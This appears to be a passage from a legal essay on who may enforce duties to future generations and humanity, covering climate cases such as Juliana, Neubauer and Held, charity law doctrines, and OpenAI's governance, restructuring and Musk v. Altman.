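This decision goes further on standing than any other discussed here, but its practical effect was smaller than that suggests. The government had not contested the children's right to bring a class action, and the children could have sued on their own behalf alone. Davide revived the lawsuit but did not cancel any licences, and he told the children they would have to add the licence holders as defendants. Justice Florentino Feliciano agreed with the result but thought the right to a "balanced and healthful ecology" extremely broad. He wanted the plaintiffs to identify a more specific legal right that the government had violated. A judge could raise the same objection to a duty to humanity.

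Germany's Federal Constitutional Court was more cautious in the 2021 case *Neubauer*. The complainants were minors and adults, most of them in Germany and some in Bangladesh and Nepal, according to Winter, a law professor in Bremen. They challenged Germany's 2019 climate statute. The court held that the statute's targets violated fundamental rights in one respect, because they lacked sufficient detail about how emissions would fall from 2031 onwards (Federal Constitutional Court, *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful*, 2021).

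The judges were protecting the complainants' own later lives. If Germany used up most of its remaining emissions before 2031, it would then have to impose drastic cuts, which would restrict almost everything people do, from driving to work to heating a flat. A post on Verfassungsblog describes a right to "intertemporal freedom", which protects people's future freedom from the effects of the state's present inaction. A teenager in 2021 could claim this right because she would still be young when the restrictions came. Behrendt (2024), in *Intertemporaler Schutz grundrechtlicher Freiheit*, finds weaknesses in how the court constructed the right.

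According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Guiding principles* (2021), the state's duty to protect life and health can extend to future generations, but only as a matter of "objective law". In German law, this means the state has the duty but no individual holds a matching right, so an unborn person has no standing to enforce it.

An AI developer could also reduce people's later options, for example by publishing a model's weights, which no future board could take back. But the German argument depends on the state itself restricting people's freedom later. The complainants in Bangladesh and Nepal could not rely on it, because German climate laws would not restrict how they lived. For the same reason, somebody who sued a company probably could not rely on it either.

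American federal courts have been less receptive. In *Juliana v. United States*, 21 young people, an environmental organisation and "Future Generations", with the climate scientist James Hansen as guardian, sued the federal government for promoting fossil fuels. They asked for an order requiring the government to plan an end to fossil fuel emissions. The majority in the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals' 2020 decision accepted that some of the plaintiffs had suffered real injuries. One had evacuated his coastal home several times because of floods. The majority also thought there was enough evidence for a trial on whether federal policies had helped to cause such injuries.

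They nevertheless ruled two to one that the plaintiffs lacked standing, because no court could give them an effective remedy. A judge would have had to supervise national energy policy for decades, because simply declaring that the government was violating the constitution would probably not have reduced the harm. Since one injured plaintiff is enough to meet the injury requirement, the majority did not need to decide whether "Future Generations" could be a plaintiff.

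The district judge later let the case continue, relying on a newer Supreme Court decision. The appeal court ordered her to dismiss it because that decision had not changed the law on this kind of remedy, according to University College Cork's *Juliana v. United States*. The Supreme Court declined to hear the plaintiffs' appeal on 24 March 2025 (SCOTUSblog, *Juliana v. United States*). The Justice Department (2025) welcomed the end of a "long saga" of nearly ten years.

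Sixteen young people in Montana won with a much smaller request. Aged 2 to 18 when they sued in 2020, they challenged a state law that barred agencies from considering greenhouse gases in environmental reviews of projects. They also asked for a court-supervised state plan to cut emissions, but the trial judge dismissed that request early on. In *Held v. State of Montana* (2024), a majority of the Montana Supreme Court held that the state constitution's right to a "clean and healthful environment" includes a stable climate. It also held that the plaintiffs had standing because the law infringed their own right, even if every other Montanan had suffered the same injury.

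The Montana Supreme Court voted six to one to strike down the state's ban on considering greenhouse gases in environmental reviews, according to its *Synopsis of the Case* (2024). The majority left open whether the state must analyse those gases for any particular project. The dissenting judge considered the injury too abstract.

Some of this could carry over to directors through their duty of care. A board that forbade its staff to estimate any effect more than five years ahead would be in much the same position as Montana's agencies. A judge could fault that policy without telling the board which models to release. Montana's constitution also requires "the state and each person" to maintain a healthy environment "for present and future generations". "Each person" might include a company, but the plaintiffs sued only the state, its governor and its agencies.

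The International Court of Justice issued its 2025 opinion on climate change in response to questions from the United Nations General Assembly, not a lawsuit. The Assembly had asked what states must do to protect the climate, and what legal consequences follow if they harm present and future generations. The court advised that both treaties and customary international law oblige states to act. It used fairness between generations only to interpret those obligations, so future people gained no claim of their own. It also advised that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate emissions by private companies. That obligation falls on governments, so it would affect a company only when the company's own government changed the law.

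### Companies and their directors

The Philippine, German and Montana judges all relied on constitutional rights that people hold against the state. A person who wants to protect future generations from a company usually needs a different legal basis.

Dutch judges have found a duty to limit emissions in the general duty of care under the country's civil code. In 2021 the environmental group Milieudefensie persuaded a court in The Hague to order Shell to cut emissions by 45% from 2019 levels by the end of 2030, including emissions from the products it sells. The court allowed Milieudefensie to represent present and future generations of Dutch residents, but not of the whole world, because climate change will affect people in different places at very different times and in different ways. In November 2024 an appeal court set aside the 45% order, although it agreed that Shell had some duty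 to limit its emissions. The duty fell on the company, not its directors, and was not fiduciary. But a court could likewise object that people's situations differ too much for anyone to sue on behalf of humanity as a whole.

The closest case on directors themselves is English. ClientEarth, an environmental law charity, owned 27 shares in Shell. In 2023 it asked the High Court of England and Wales for permission to continue a derivative suit, in which someone else, usually a shareholder, brings a company's claim on its behalf. The charity accused Shell's directors of mismanaging the risk that climate change posed to the company and of failing to comply with the Dutch order.

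ClientEarth relied on two duties in the Companies Act 2006. The first requires directors to act in the way they believe in good faith will promote the company's success for the benefit of its members as a whole. In doing so they must consider, among other things, the long-term consequences of their decisions and the effect on the community and the environment. The second requires them to use reasonable care, skill and diligence. ClientEarth argued that for a company such as Shell these duties implied six more specific ones, including a duty to give "appropriate weight" to climate risk.

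Trower (2023) refused permission in *ClientEarth v Shell Plc*. He held that the law requires directors to consider the environment but lets them decide how much weight to give it. Directors who honestly but unreasonably misjudge what is good for the company do not breach the duty to promote its success. To prove a lack of care, ClientEarth had to show that Shell's strategy fell outside the range of reasonable decisions. It had no proper expert evidence, and its main witness was one of its own lawyers, who disclaimed any expertise in climate science or oil prices. It also did not explain how the directors went wrong in balancing climate risk against the many other things that a business of Shell's size has to consider.

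The remedy was also a problem, as it had been in *Juliana*. ClientEarth wanted an order that the directors adopt a climate strategy that complied with their duties, but Trower found this too imprecise to enforce. He also saw no legitimate purpose in merely declaring that they had broken the law. Shareholders who disapproved could say so by voting at a general meeting. In 2021, 88.4% of the votes had supported Shell's strategy, and in 2022, 80% supported a progress report. The shareholders who backed ClientEarth's lawsuit held about 0.17% of the shares.

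ClientEarth's small holding also counted against it. Trower inferred that an organisation with 27 shares would not bring such a large and expensive claim mainly to benefit Shell's shareholders. He thought its real aim was to impose its own views on climate policy, which would mean it was not suing in good faith. In November 2023 the Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *ClientEarth v. Shell's Board of Directors*.

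English law lets an advocate for future generations bring a derivative suit if she buys a share, but if she sues mainly for the sake of people in 2150, a judge may decide that she is misusing the procedure. That objection would be weaker against a developer whose legal purpose is to benefit humanity, because its directors are supposed to care about those people. Trower's decision does not bind courts in Delaware, but his reluctance to second-guess directors resembles the business judgment rule, and his point about imprecise orders would be just as relevant there. A judge could hardly order a board to "adopt a strategy that benefits future generations", but could more easily order it to complete a particular safety test that it had bound itself to carry out before releasing a model.

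### The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 created a commissioner, whom the Welsh ministers appoint, to act as a guardian of future generations' ability to meet their needs. The commissioner advises public bodies such as councils and health boards, monitors their progress and can review how well they take account of the long term. The commissioner can do this without going to court, proving an injury, owning a share or identifying the people who will be born.

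After a review, the commissioner can make recommendations. A public body must take all reasonable steps to follow them, unless it is satisfied that there is a good reason not to or decides on an alternative. It must also publish its response. The commissioner cannot fine a public body, cancel its decisions or order it to do anything.

The office can still influence decisions. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, publicly opposed a new stretch of motorway near Newport, and in 2019 the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, decided not to build it, citing the cost and the damage to the environment. But Howe could not have stopped the road if he had wanted it. A public guardian over AGI developers, which some people have proposed, would need stronger powers than hers to prevent the release of a dangerous model. The Welsh Act also applies only to public bodies, so an AI company based in Cardiff would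 have no duties under it.

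## Charities: a duty to a purpose instead of a person

Under the rule in *Morice*, a private trust for humanity fails because no particular person can ask a court to enforce it. A charity does not need such a person, because its founder names a purpose and the attorney general represents the public if the people in charge neglect that purpose.

The law must recognise the purpose as charitable. The usual list, which American courts took from England, includes relieving poverty, advancing education or religion, promoting health, and other purposes that benefit the community. The beneficiaries must also be an indefinite class, which is the reverse of the rule for private trusts. The $50,000 for the eight-year-old granddaughter is not charitable, even if her grandfather meant it for her education, because only she can receive it. The same sum could be charitable if it funded scholarships for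 girls in Ohio, because nobody knows in advance who will win them. In *United States v. Mount Vernon Mortgage Corporation*, a 1954 case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the federal government sued on behalf of a library foundation's "unknown beneficiaries" to undo its trustees' transfers of shares.

A fund can benefit a large group and still be too private to be charitable. In *Oppenheim v Tobacco Securities Trust* (1951), the House of Lords held that a fund to educate the children of a tobacco company's employees was not charitable, even though the company had more than 110,000 employees, because the children were connected only by their parents' employer. A purpose of benefiting humanity easily passes this test because it doesn't depend on such a connection.

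Whether the purpose is charitable is less obvious, since many activities, such as selling cheap, reliable refrigerators, benefit humanity without being charity. Cracherode's gift failed because benevolence and liberality were wider than charity, and a bare purpose of "benefiting humanity" might fail for the same reason. OpenAI avoided this problem by stating in its certificate of incorporation, attached to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) in California, that it exists "exclusively for charitable and/or educational purposes" as federal tax law defines them. The tax authority granted it a tax exemption in November 2016.

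So a purpose of benefiting all of humanity can be valid for a charity even though it would fail as a private trust, but the fisherman in Ghana still ordinarily has no right to sue.

### Trustees or company directors?

A charity can be a trust or a corporation, and for decades American lawyers have disagreed about whether the directors of a charitable corporation should meet the stricter standards of a trustee.

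The best-known case is *Stern v. Lucy Webb Hayes National Training School for Deaconesses and Missionaries* (1974), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Patients of Sibley Memorial Hospital, a nonprofit, sued because its board had left large sums of the hospital's money in accounts that paid little or no interest, at banks where some board members held positions. Judge Gerhard Gesell applied the corporate standard, which makes directors liable for gross negligence, rather than the stricter trust standard, under which a trustee can be liable for ordinary negligence. He still found that the directors had breached their duty by failing to supervise the hospital's investments at all. But he declined to remove them or make them pay damages, and instead ordered better disclosure and regular review of the investments.

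Delaware's leading case is *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), in which the state's Supreme Court also chose corporate standards. Fred M. Kirby set up a charitable foundation in 1931. By the 1980s his grandson Fred ran both the foundation and Alleghany, a company whose shares made up 80% of the foundation's assets. Federal tax law required the foundation to sell most of those shares, and in 1985 it swapped them for American Express shares that Alleghany owned. All four of the foundation's directors held large blocks of Alleghany stock, so they stood to gain if the foundation got a poor deal. The state's attorney general challenged the swap.

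Trust law almost never allows a trustee to make a deal like this. The attorney general argued that charitable trusts and charitable corporations serve the same ends and should follow the same rules. The court replied that it should respect the founder's choice of a corporation. Directors with a conflict of interest could therefore save the deal by proving that its price and the way they negotiated it were entirely fair to the foundation. They succeeded, mainly because any other buyer would have demanded a discount.

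The court added that people who control a charitable corporation have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets", which ordinary business directors do not have. A judge will not second-guess the wisdom of their decisions, but an action that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to the goals or the assets is *ultra vires*, beyond the corporation's powers. The directors of a cancer charity would be acting within their powers if they made the poor decision to fund a mediocre laboratory over a brilliant one, but not if they spent the whole endowment on a football club, even after studying the purchase carefully.

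Some lawyers describe this as a third duty, obedience to the charity's purpose, alongside care and loyalty. The law firm Duane Morris (2006) traced it to trust law and wrote that a board can breach it even after satisfying the other two duties and the business judgment rule. So charity directors still owe at least one duty inherited from trust law, even under the corporate standard that *Stern* and *Oberly* adopted.

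*Oberly* also illustrates a breach without a remedy. The foundation's certificate required at least three members, who elected the directors, and Fred had been the only member for eleven years. The court held that this was clearly too long. But Fred had since appointed his wife and children, and nobody could say whom he would have chosen earlier, so the court had nothing left to order.

Directors may also avoid paying damages. Barrett notes in the Indiana Law Journal that the Delaware statute letting corporations limit directors' personal liability in their certificates covers corporations without stock, which include most charities. OpenAI's 2015 certificate did not contain such a limit.

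California's statute for charitable corporations requires directors to act in good faith, in what they believe to be the corporation's best interests, and with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, including reasonable inquiry. Courts usually apply the law of the state of incorporation to directors' duties, so Delaware's rules matter more for OpenAI, but California supervises charitable assets held there. In April 2025 the San Francisco Foundation and other groups, citing the 1967 decision *Lynch v. Spilman*, told California's attorney general that all the assets of a charity operating in the state are in a charitable trust. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) answered that *Lynch* concerned a nonprofit accused of giving its property to its own members for nothing, and that OpenAI had done nothing similar.

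Other courts resist the comparison with trusts. When alumni of Howard University sued over changes to its bylaws, a federal court in Washington held that the university was not a charitable trust, according to Nonprofit Issues' *Howard University Alumni Lack Standing To Contest Violation of University Bylaws*.

### When a purpose fails

A charity can outlast its purpose. Under the doctrine of *cy pres* (Norman French for "as near as possible"), a court can redirect the charity's money to a similar purpose if the original one has become impossible, impracticable or unlawful. In *Jackson v. Phillips* (1867), a Massachusetts court considered a bequest to promote the abolition of slavery. The United States had abolished slavery by the time the court ruled, so the court let the money be used to educate freed people.

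Judges are much less willing to redirect money just because it could do more good elsewhere. Beryl Buck left oil shares to help the needy in Marin County, one of the richest places in California, and their value later rose to more than $250 million. The San Francisco Foundation, which managed the fund, asked a court to let it spend some of the money in poorer counties nearby. The judge refused in 1986 because the money could still be spent in Marin, even if inefficiently. OpenAI's directors would face the same objection if they wanted to fund malaria nets instead of AI research because nets would do more for humanity.

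A charitable corporation can also amend its purpose clause, as OpenAI did in April 2020. States differ on whether it can then spend earlier donations on the new purpose.

### The 2015 certificate, clause by clause

OpenAI's original certificate is about two pages long. The table pairs its main clauses with invented examples of what directors could and could not do under them.

| Clause | Conduct it would forbid | Conduct it would allow |
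|---|---|---|
| The specific purpose is funding "research, development and distribution" of AI technology | Closing the laboratory and spending the money on hospitals | Choosing which AI research to fund |
| The technology "will benefit the public" | Building a system for the directors' own use | Releasing a useful model that carries some risk |
| OpenAI "will seek to open source technology" when applicable | Refusing ever to consider publication | Keeping a dangerous model private |
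| OpenAI is not organised "for the private gain of any person" | Running the charity to make its founders rich | Paying engineers a competitive salary |
| Its property is "irrevocably dedicated" to its purposes, and no assets may benefit insiders or other private persons | Selling software to a director for half its value | Selling software at a fair price and spending the proceeds on AI research |
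| On dissolution, its remaining assets go to another tax-exempt charity or to government for a public purpose | Sharing out the remaining money among the directors | Giving it to a university |

The clauses about money are much firmer than those about technology. "Irrevocably dedicated" gives directors very little discretion, whereas "will benefit the public" reads almost like a forecast, and "when applicable" lets them decide when open source applies. The certificate does not mention safety or AGI, and it does not require OpenAI to build anything, since OpenAI could fulfil the specific purpose entirely by making grants. Even the dissolution clause would permit a gift to a religious charity with no connection to AI.

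OpenAI told the tax authority in 2016 that it did not plan to enter joint ventures with for-profit organisations or play any role in developing commercial products, ABC News reported. It later did both. OpenAI had described its plans, and the certificate did not forbid either activity as long as the charity's assets kept serving its purposes. OpenAI says that when it moved assets into its for-profit arm in 2019, the nonprofit received a stake worth their fair market value, based on an independent valuation.

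OpenAI's bylaws made the serving directors its only members and gave them the exclusive right to elect and remove directors. This left them unusually free to put the mission first.

### Could the directors let OpenAI collapse?

The directors used that freedom on 17 November 2023, when they dismissed Sam Altman. The dismissal is fairly easy to defend. The State of Delaware lists hiring and firing executives among the decisions that the business judgment rule protects. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury in Musk's lawsuit that a nonprofit's board may properly discharge a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and the other side had its own experts, including some to rebut him (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Musk v. Altman*, 2026), but this point is hardly controversial.

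The directors' reasons for dismissing Altman were mostly about supervision. Fortune (2026) reported that Helen Toner, one of the directors, testified about a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight. Her colleague Tasha McCauley said they had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what he told them. Shortly after the dismissal, Toner denied in a post quoted by Fortune (2023) that the directors had wanted to slow down OpenAI's work.

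The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* describes a meeting days later at which executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return. They said this would be inconsistent with its mission, and Toner answered that it would be consistent. Sutskever, a co-founder who was also on the board, testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but that at the time his answer was "definitely" no.

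In principle, Toner had a good argument. A charity exists for its purpose, and sometimes the purpose is better served without the charity. A foundation set up to eradicate smallpox, for example, should not let the disease persist so that the foundation can continue. OpenAI's Charter also commits the company to stop competing with and start assisting a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" if one comes close to building AGI first. Investors had agreed in writing that the Charter came first, so they had little ground for complaint. And if directors had strong evidence that OpenAI was heading for a catastrophe and that they could not control the company, keeping it going would itself breach their duty.

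But *Oberly* requires directors to protect a charity's assets as well as advance its goals, so they would need a convincing reason to let the assets disappear. If OpenAI had collapsed, its researchers would have kept their knowledge, and many of them had threatened to join Microsoft, whose directors owe no duty to humanity. The board therefore had to compare OpenAI under a charity's control with much the same team under an ordinary company's control, and collapse could easily have been worse for the mission.

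The duty of care is also a problem. Sutskever had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most or all of its screenshots came from one executive, Mira Murati. Sutskever had not checked several of the memo's claims with the people involved, and did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo, the model at the centre of one accusation, had gone through OpenAI's safety review. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's highest court found directors grossly negligent for approving the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting, largely on the basis of a short oral presentation.

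OpenAI's directors were probably better informed than that about Altman, since McCauley described repeated crises over a longer period. But before letting the company fail, they would also have needed to find out where the staff would go, what rights Microsoft had to the models, and whether a safer developer could take over the work. They explored one alternative, a merger with Anthropic, but Sutskever recalled that the talks were extremely brief and ended over practical obstacles. Directors could probably let OpenAI collapse lawfully if they had investigated those questions and still concluded that the mission required it. The testimony contains little evidence that this board had done so.

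No judge had to decide, because the board agreed within the week to restore Altman, and most of its members gave up their seats. The employees had no legal right to choose their chief executive, and Microsoft had no seat on the board, but Microsoft could hire the employees if they resigned. The directors' legal control of the charity's property did not extend to the employees' knowledge, which made up much of OpenAI's value.

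OpenAI later told California's attorney general that the nonprofit had "emerged stronger than ever", with five new independent directors and a whistleblower hotline. It rejected the suggestion that employees had supported Altman only to protect their shares. But the advocacy group Public Citizen warned the same office that the nonprofit might be acting under the effective control of its own for-profit subsidiary. That worry seems reasonable even if every employee acted sincerely, because future directors know what happened to the last ones who dismissed Altman and may be afraid to use their legal power to do the same.

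### Is control of OpenAI for sale?

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan for its nonprofit to give up control of the business. The nonprofit would receive shares in a new public benefit corporation and fund work in areas such as health care, education and science. Not for Private Gain (2025), a campaign by former OpenAI employees, law professors and others, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan.

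The campaign argued that no price could compensate the nonprofit for giving up control of OpenAI. OpenAI's purpose, in the amended certificate of 2020, is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Controlling a leading developer lets the nonprofit pursue that purpose directly, and even hundreds of billions of dollars could not buy comparable influence elsewhere. Funding schools and clinics would not make up for the loss, because that is a different purpose. The letter compares the plan to a nonprofit for nuclear safety selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes. It concludes that giving up control would be *ultra vires* under *Oberly*.

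On 5 May 2025 OpenAI changed its plan so that the nonprofit would keep control. Ten days later its lawyers defended the revised plan in a letter to California's attorney general. They were answering the petition from the San Francisco Foundation and its allies, so the letter does not directly address the claim that control has no price. Their main argument was that the mission needs more capital than donors could provide. GPT-3, released in 2020, took over 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 had two years earlier. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI in a single year and Google $75 billion, and many potential investors had turned OpenAI down because of its unusual structure. The lawyers warned that if OpenAI fell behind, companies with no charitable mission would control AGI.

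This argument is plausible, but it depends on OpenAI being better for humanity than its rivals. The campaign had anticipated the argument. It wrote in its letter that the main difference between OpenAI and those rivals was the nonprofit's duty to put humanity first, so giving up control in order to win the race would remove the main reason for wanting OpenAI to win. That objection is strong against the December plan but weaker against the revised one, under which the nonprofit alone would appoint the new corporation's directors and could remove them at any time.

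Not for Private Gain still objected in an update that May, pointing out that directors of a public benefit corporation have to weigh stockholders' interests no matter who appoints them. The nonprofit could dismiss a board that put profit ahead of the mission, but the replacements would have the same legal duty and might feel bound to make the same choice.

*Oberly* can support either side. The court held that the Kirby foundation's members did not have to approve the swap, because exchanging one portfolio of shares for another of similar value did not substantially affect the foundation's purpose. If OpenAI's purpose is to fund AI research, as the 2015 certificate put it, then exchanging control for shares could be defended in much the same way, and a court's main concern should be whether the nonprofit got a fair price. If its purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, control matters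 in itself, and the campaign has the stronger argument about what directors ought to do. It might still have lost in court. Under *Oberly*, judges should not second-guess a charity's decisions, and directors without conflicts of interest could reasonably believe that a well-funded OpenAI under looser control would do more for humanity than a tightly controlled one that had fallen behind. A judge would have to find the threat to the mission "palpable", which would be hard to prove because experts dispute the technology's effects.

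At the 2026 trial, the lawyers argued mostly about price. Schizer testified that the nonprofit had given up significant value, both when Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and in the 2025 reorganisation, without properly evaluating what it got in return. OpenAI's lawyer replied that the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion, and asked whether there was any part of the mission it could not afford. Schizer said the nonprofit could have had more. Because Musk had sued too late, the court did not decide whether the price was fair or whether the directors could sell control.

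By then, the attorneys general had let the reorganisation go ahead on negotiated terms, including a rule that safety decisions must put the mission first. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the result "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission", but also a substantial improvement on the original plan.

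## Who may sue when a charity's directors abandon its purpose

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI reached a jury because a judge accepted that a donor could bring it. An ordinary member of the public in California who thinks a charity has abandoned its purpose can write to the attorney general, complain to a newspaper or stop giving. If she sues, a judge will almost certainly dismiss the case without considering whether she is right.

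A teacher lacks standing to sue OpenAI's directors because they owe their duty to the charity's purpose. Unlike a granddaughter whose trustee spends her $50,000, the teacher has lost nothing of her own. The same is true of a fisherman in Ghana, although OpenAI's purpose covers them both. They have to rely on the attorney general to sue.

### Why the attorney general speaks for the public

American states took this arrangement from England, where the Attorney General sued on behalf of the Crown to protect charities. The usual justification is that lawsuits divert a charity's money from its purpose. If one person in every million sued OpenAI for failing humanity, it would face about 8,000 lawsuits, some demanding that it release a model and others that it delete the same model. A single public official can choose a position and settle the matter for everyone. Fewer people would also volunteer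 for a food bank's board if anyone who disliked its decisions could sue them.

Attorneys general have powers that private plaintiffs lack. They can usually demand a charity's records before suing, and they can ask a court to remove directors or stop a sale. They can also negotiate, as the attorneys general of California and Delaware did over OpenAI's reorganisation.

Many states assign only a few lawyers to oversee thousands of charities. Those lawyers concentrate on obvious theft, such as a fake fund for veterans, and most would struggle to judge whether an AI laboratory's safety testing serves humanity. An attorney general can also decline to act, and courts very rarely order one to sue.

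Politics can distort the decision too, since voters elect the attorney general in most states, including California and Delaware. In 2002 the trustees of a Pennsylvania charity that runs a school for poor children wanted to sell its controlling stake in the Hershey chocolate company. The charity had more than half its wealth in that one company, so there was a good case for selling. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, asked a court to stop the sale because it might harm the town of Hershey. The court issued an injunction and the trustees gave up. Fisher may have sincerely believed that he was protecting the public, but he mostly protected local workers and residents rather than the children the charity existed to serve.

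The same thing could happen with a purpose that covers the world. California and Delaware have about 40 million residents between them, roughly 0.5% of humanity, and the fisherman cannot vote in either state. If delaying a model would protect people everywhere but eliminate jobs in San Francisco, California's attorney general would have an electoral reason not to take action against the company.

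### Directors who disagree with their colleagues

Courts have allowed several exceptions, and the least controversial is for fellow directors. In the early 1960s, most of the trustees of a college in Los Angeles decided to stop teaching osteopathy, then a separate branch of medicine, and turn the college into an ordinary medical school. Some of the other trustees sued, and in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964) the California Supreme Court let them proceed. Until then, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California, according to a 2026 ruling in Musk's case (*Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, reproduced by FindLaw).

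Justice Roger Traynor reasoned that the attorney general might never hear about misconduct inside a charity, and had too many other responsibilities to supervise every charity closely. He accepted that charities need protection from harassing lawsuits. But trustees are few and already have the job of managing the charity, so letting them sue would not give everyone the right to sue.

A board cannot avoid *Holt* by voting out the director who sues. Debra Turner, a director of the Conrad Prebys Foundation in San Diego, accused her colleagues of breaching their duties, partly by approving a multimillion-dollar settlement with the founder's disinherited son. While the case was pending, her term ended and the board did not re-elect her. A lower court held that she had therefore lost standing. In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), the California Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that directors accused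 of wrongdoing could otherwise end a lawsuit by removing the person who brought it.

*Turner* protects only directors who file before they leave. Toner and McCauley gave up their seats on OpenAI's board in 2023 without suing, so they would probably have had no standing afterwards. A director in their position would need to hire lawyers, pay them herself at least at first, and sue her colleagues within days, while those colleagues were negotiating over whether the company would survive. Directors may therefore seldom sue, although they have the best information and the clearest right to do so.

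These are California decisions and OpenAI is a Delaware corporation, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who presided over Musk's case, was willing to apply California's rules on standing because OpenAI has its headquarters and built up its charitable assets in California.

### People with a special interest

A court may also hear a suit from someone with a much more direct stake in a charity than the general public has. In *Hooker v. Edes Home* (1990), elderly widows sued a charity set up to house poor, aged widows from Georgetown, in Washington, because its trustees planned to close the home and sell it. The District of Columbia's highest court allowed the suit because the widows belonged to a small, clearly defined group whom the home existed to serve, and because they were challenging a step that threatened the charity's existence. They would have had a much weaker case if they had complained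 only about the home's day-to-day management.

This exception is almost useless to someone who wants to enforce a duty to humanity. The broader a charity's purpose is, the less likely any one person is to have a special interest in it, and OpenAI's purpose covers everyone rather than a small group like the widows of Georgetown. A researcher to whom the OpenAI Foundation has promised a grant could perhaps sue over the grant, but that would not give her a right to challenge the company's safety decisions.

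### Donors

Courts disagree most about whether donors may sue. The Carl J. Herzog Foundation gave the University of Bridgeport about $250,000 for scholarships in medical subjects, and the university used the money for nursing students. The university later closed its nursing school, and the foundation alleged that the scholarship money had gone into general funds. In *Herzog* (1997), Connecticut's Supreme Court held that the foundation could not sue. The court reasoned that only the attorney general can enforce the terms of a completed gift, unless the donor reserved that right when making it.

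A New York appeal court took the opposite view in *Smithers v. St. Luke's-Roosevelt Hospital Center* (2001). R. Brinkley Smithers had pledged $10 million to the hospital in 1971 for an alcoholism treatment centre in its own building. After his death, his widow sued over the hospital's plan to sell the building. The state's attorney general had already settled with the hospital, but the widow considered the terms too weak. The court let her sue on behalf of her husband's estate, reasoning that a donor is better placed than the attorney general to notice when a charity ignores the donor's wishes, and cares more about them.

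*Smithers* seems right that donors are likely to watch how their gifts are used. If a donor specifies in writing that the money is for a particular clinic, checking whether the clinic still exists is also fairly easy. But a donor who wins in court enforces their own wishes, which may differ from what the charity's purpose requires. The donor, Smithers, wanted a separate building, but a hospital might reasonably think it could treat more alcoholics without one.

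### Suing in the attorney general's name

Someone without standing can ask the attorney general for permission to sue as a relator. The relator brings the case in the state's name and normally pays for it, while the attorney general keeps control and can end it. This helps an understaffed office, because the relator does most of the work, and it lets the attorney general turn away people who only want to harass a charity. It does not help if the attorney general refuses to act.

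Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, applied to California's attorney general for relator status. The attorney general denied their application in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). Musk therefore had to rely on his own standing as a donor.

### The federal requirement of an injury

State courts set their own rules on standing, but in federal court the US Constitution requires a plaintiff to have suffered a concrete injury of her own, which the defendant caused and a court could remedy. The young plaintiffs in *Juliana* failed because the court held that it could not remedy their injuries. A person who complained only that OpenAI was doing too little for humanity would probably fail to show an injury of her own, since everyone else would have the same grievance. Even if California passed a law allowing any resident to enforce a charity's purpose,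 a federal judge would still turn away a resident who had no injury.

This mattered to Musk because he chose a federal court. He first sued in a San Francisco state court in February 2024, but withdrew that case and filed a new one in federal court on 5 August.

### *Musk v. Altman*: did the gifts create a trust?

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million, according to FindLaw. He paid $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017, and another $12.7 million in office rent until September 2020. He argued that these gifts had created a charitable trust requiring OpenAI to use the money as he had specified, and that Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, had breached the trust by turning OpenAI into a business.

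A gift to a charity does not normally create a separate trust. If a donor gives a hospital $1 million without saying how to spend it, the hospital can use the money for anything within its general purposes, but if she gives it for medical research, the hospital may hold it in trust for research. Musk said he had given to OpenAI on the conditions that it remain a nonprofit and share its technology openly. OpenAI replied that he had given for its general purposes, and it maintained that nobody had promised it would stay a nonprofit forever, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

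In March 2025, Gonzalez Rogers refused Musk's request for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped OpenAI's reorganisation until the trial. She considered it "a toss-up" whether a trust existed, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, but she offered an early trial because of the public interest in the question. She wrote that if the donations had created a trust, "the balance of equities would certainly tip toward plaintiffs". Fortune took this as a strong hint that she would then be inclined to block the reorganisation.

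Joe Grundfest, an emeritus professor at Stanford Law School, told Local News Matters that the decision was really a win for Musk. The judge had not disputed OpenAI's unflattering account of Musk's motives, but she had treated whether the charity was complying with its purpose as a separate question that affected the public.

In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees tried to support Musk's case with an amicus brief, a filing in which non-parties offer a court information or arguments. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, filed the brief, in which they wrote that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit roots. One of them called Altman "a person of low integrity" and accused him of lying to staff about how much he knew of agreements that barred departing employees from ever criticising the company.

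The former employees probably understood OpenAI's promises better than almost anyone outside it, and some may have accepted jobs there because of them. But filing an amicus brief did not give them a claim. They could not question a witness, ask for a remedy or appeal, and their part in the case would have ended if Musk had settled.

In May 2025 the judge dismissed some of Musk's claims, including one for breach of fiduciary duty, but let others continue.

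### The ruling of January 2026

OpenAI then asked the judge to decide the case in its favour without a trial. It argued that Musk could not sue as a donor, and that in any case he had not given the money to OpenAI himself. She rejected both arguments on 15 January 2026.

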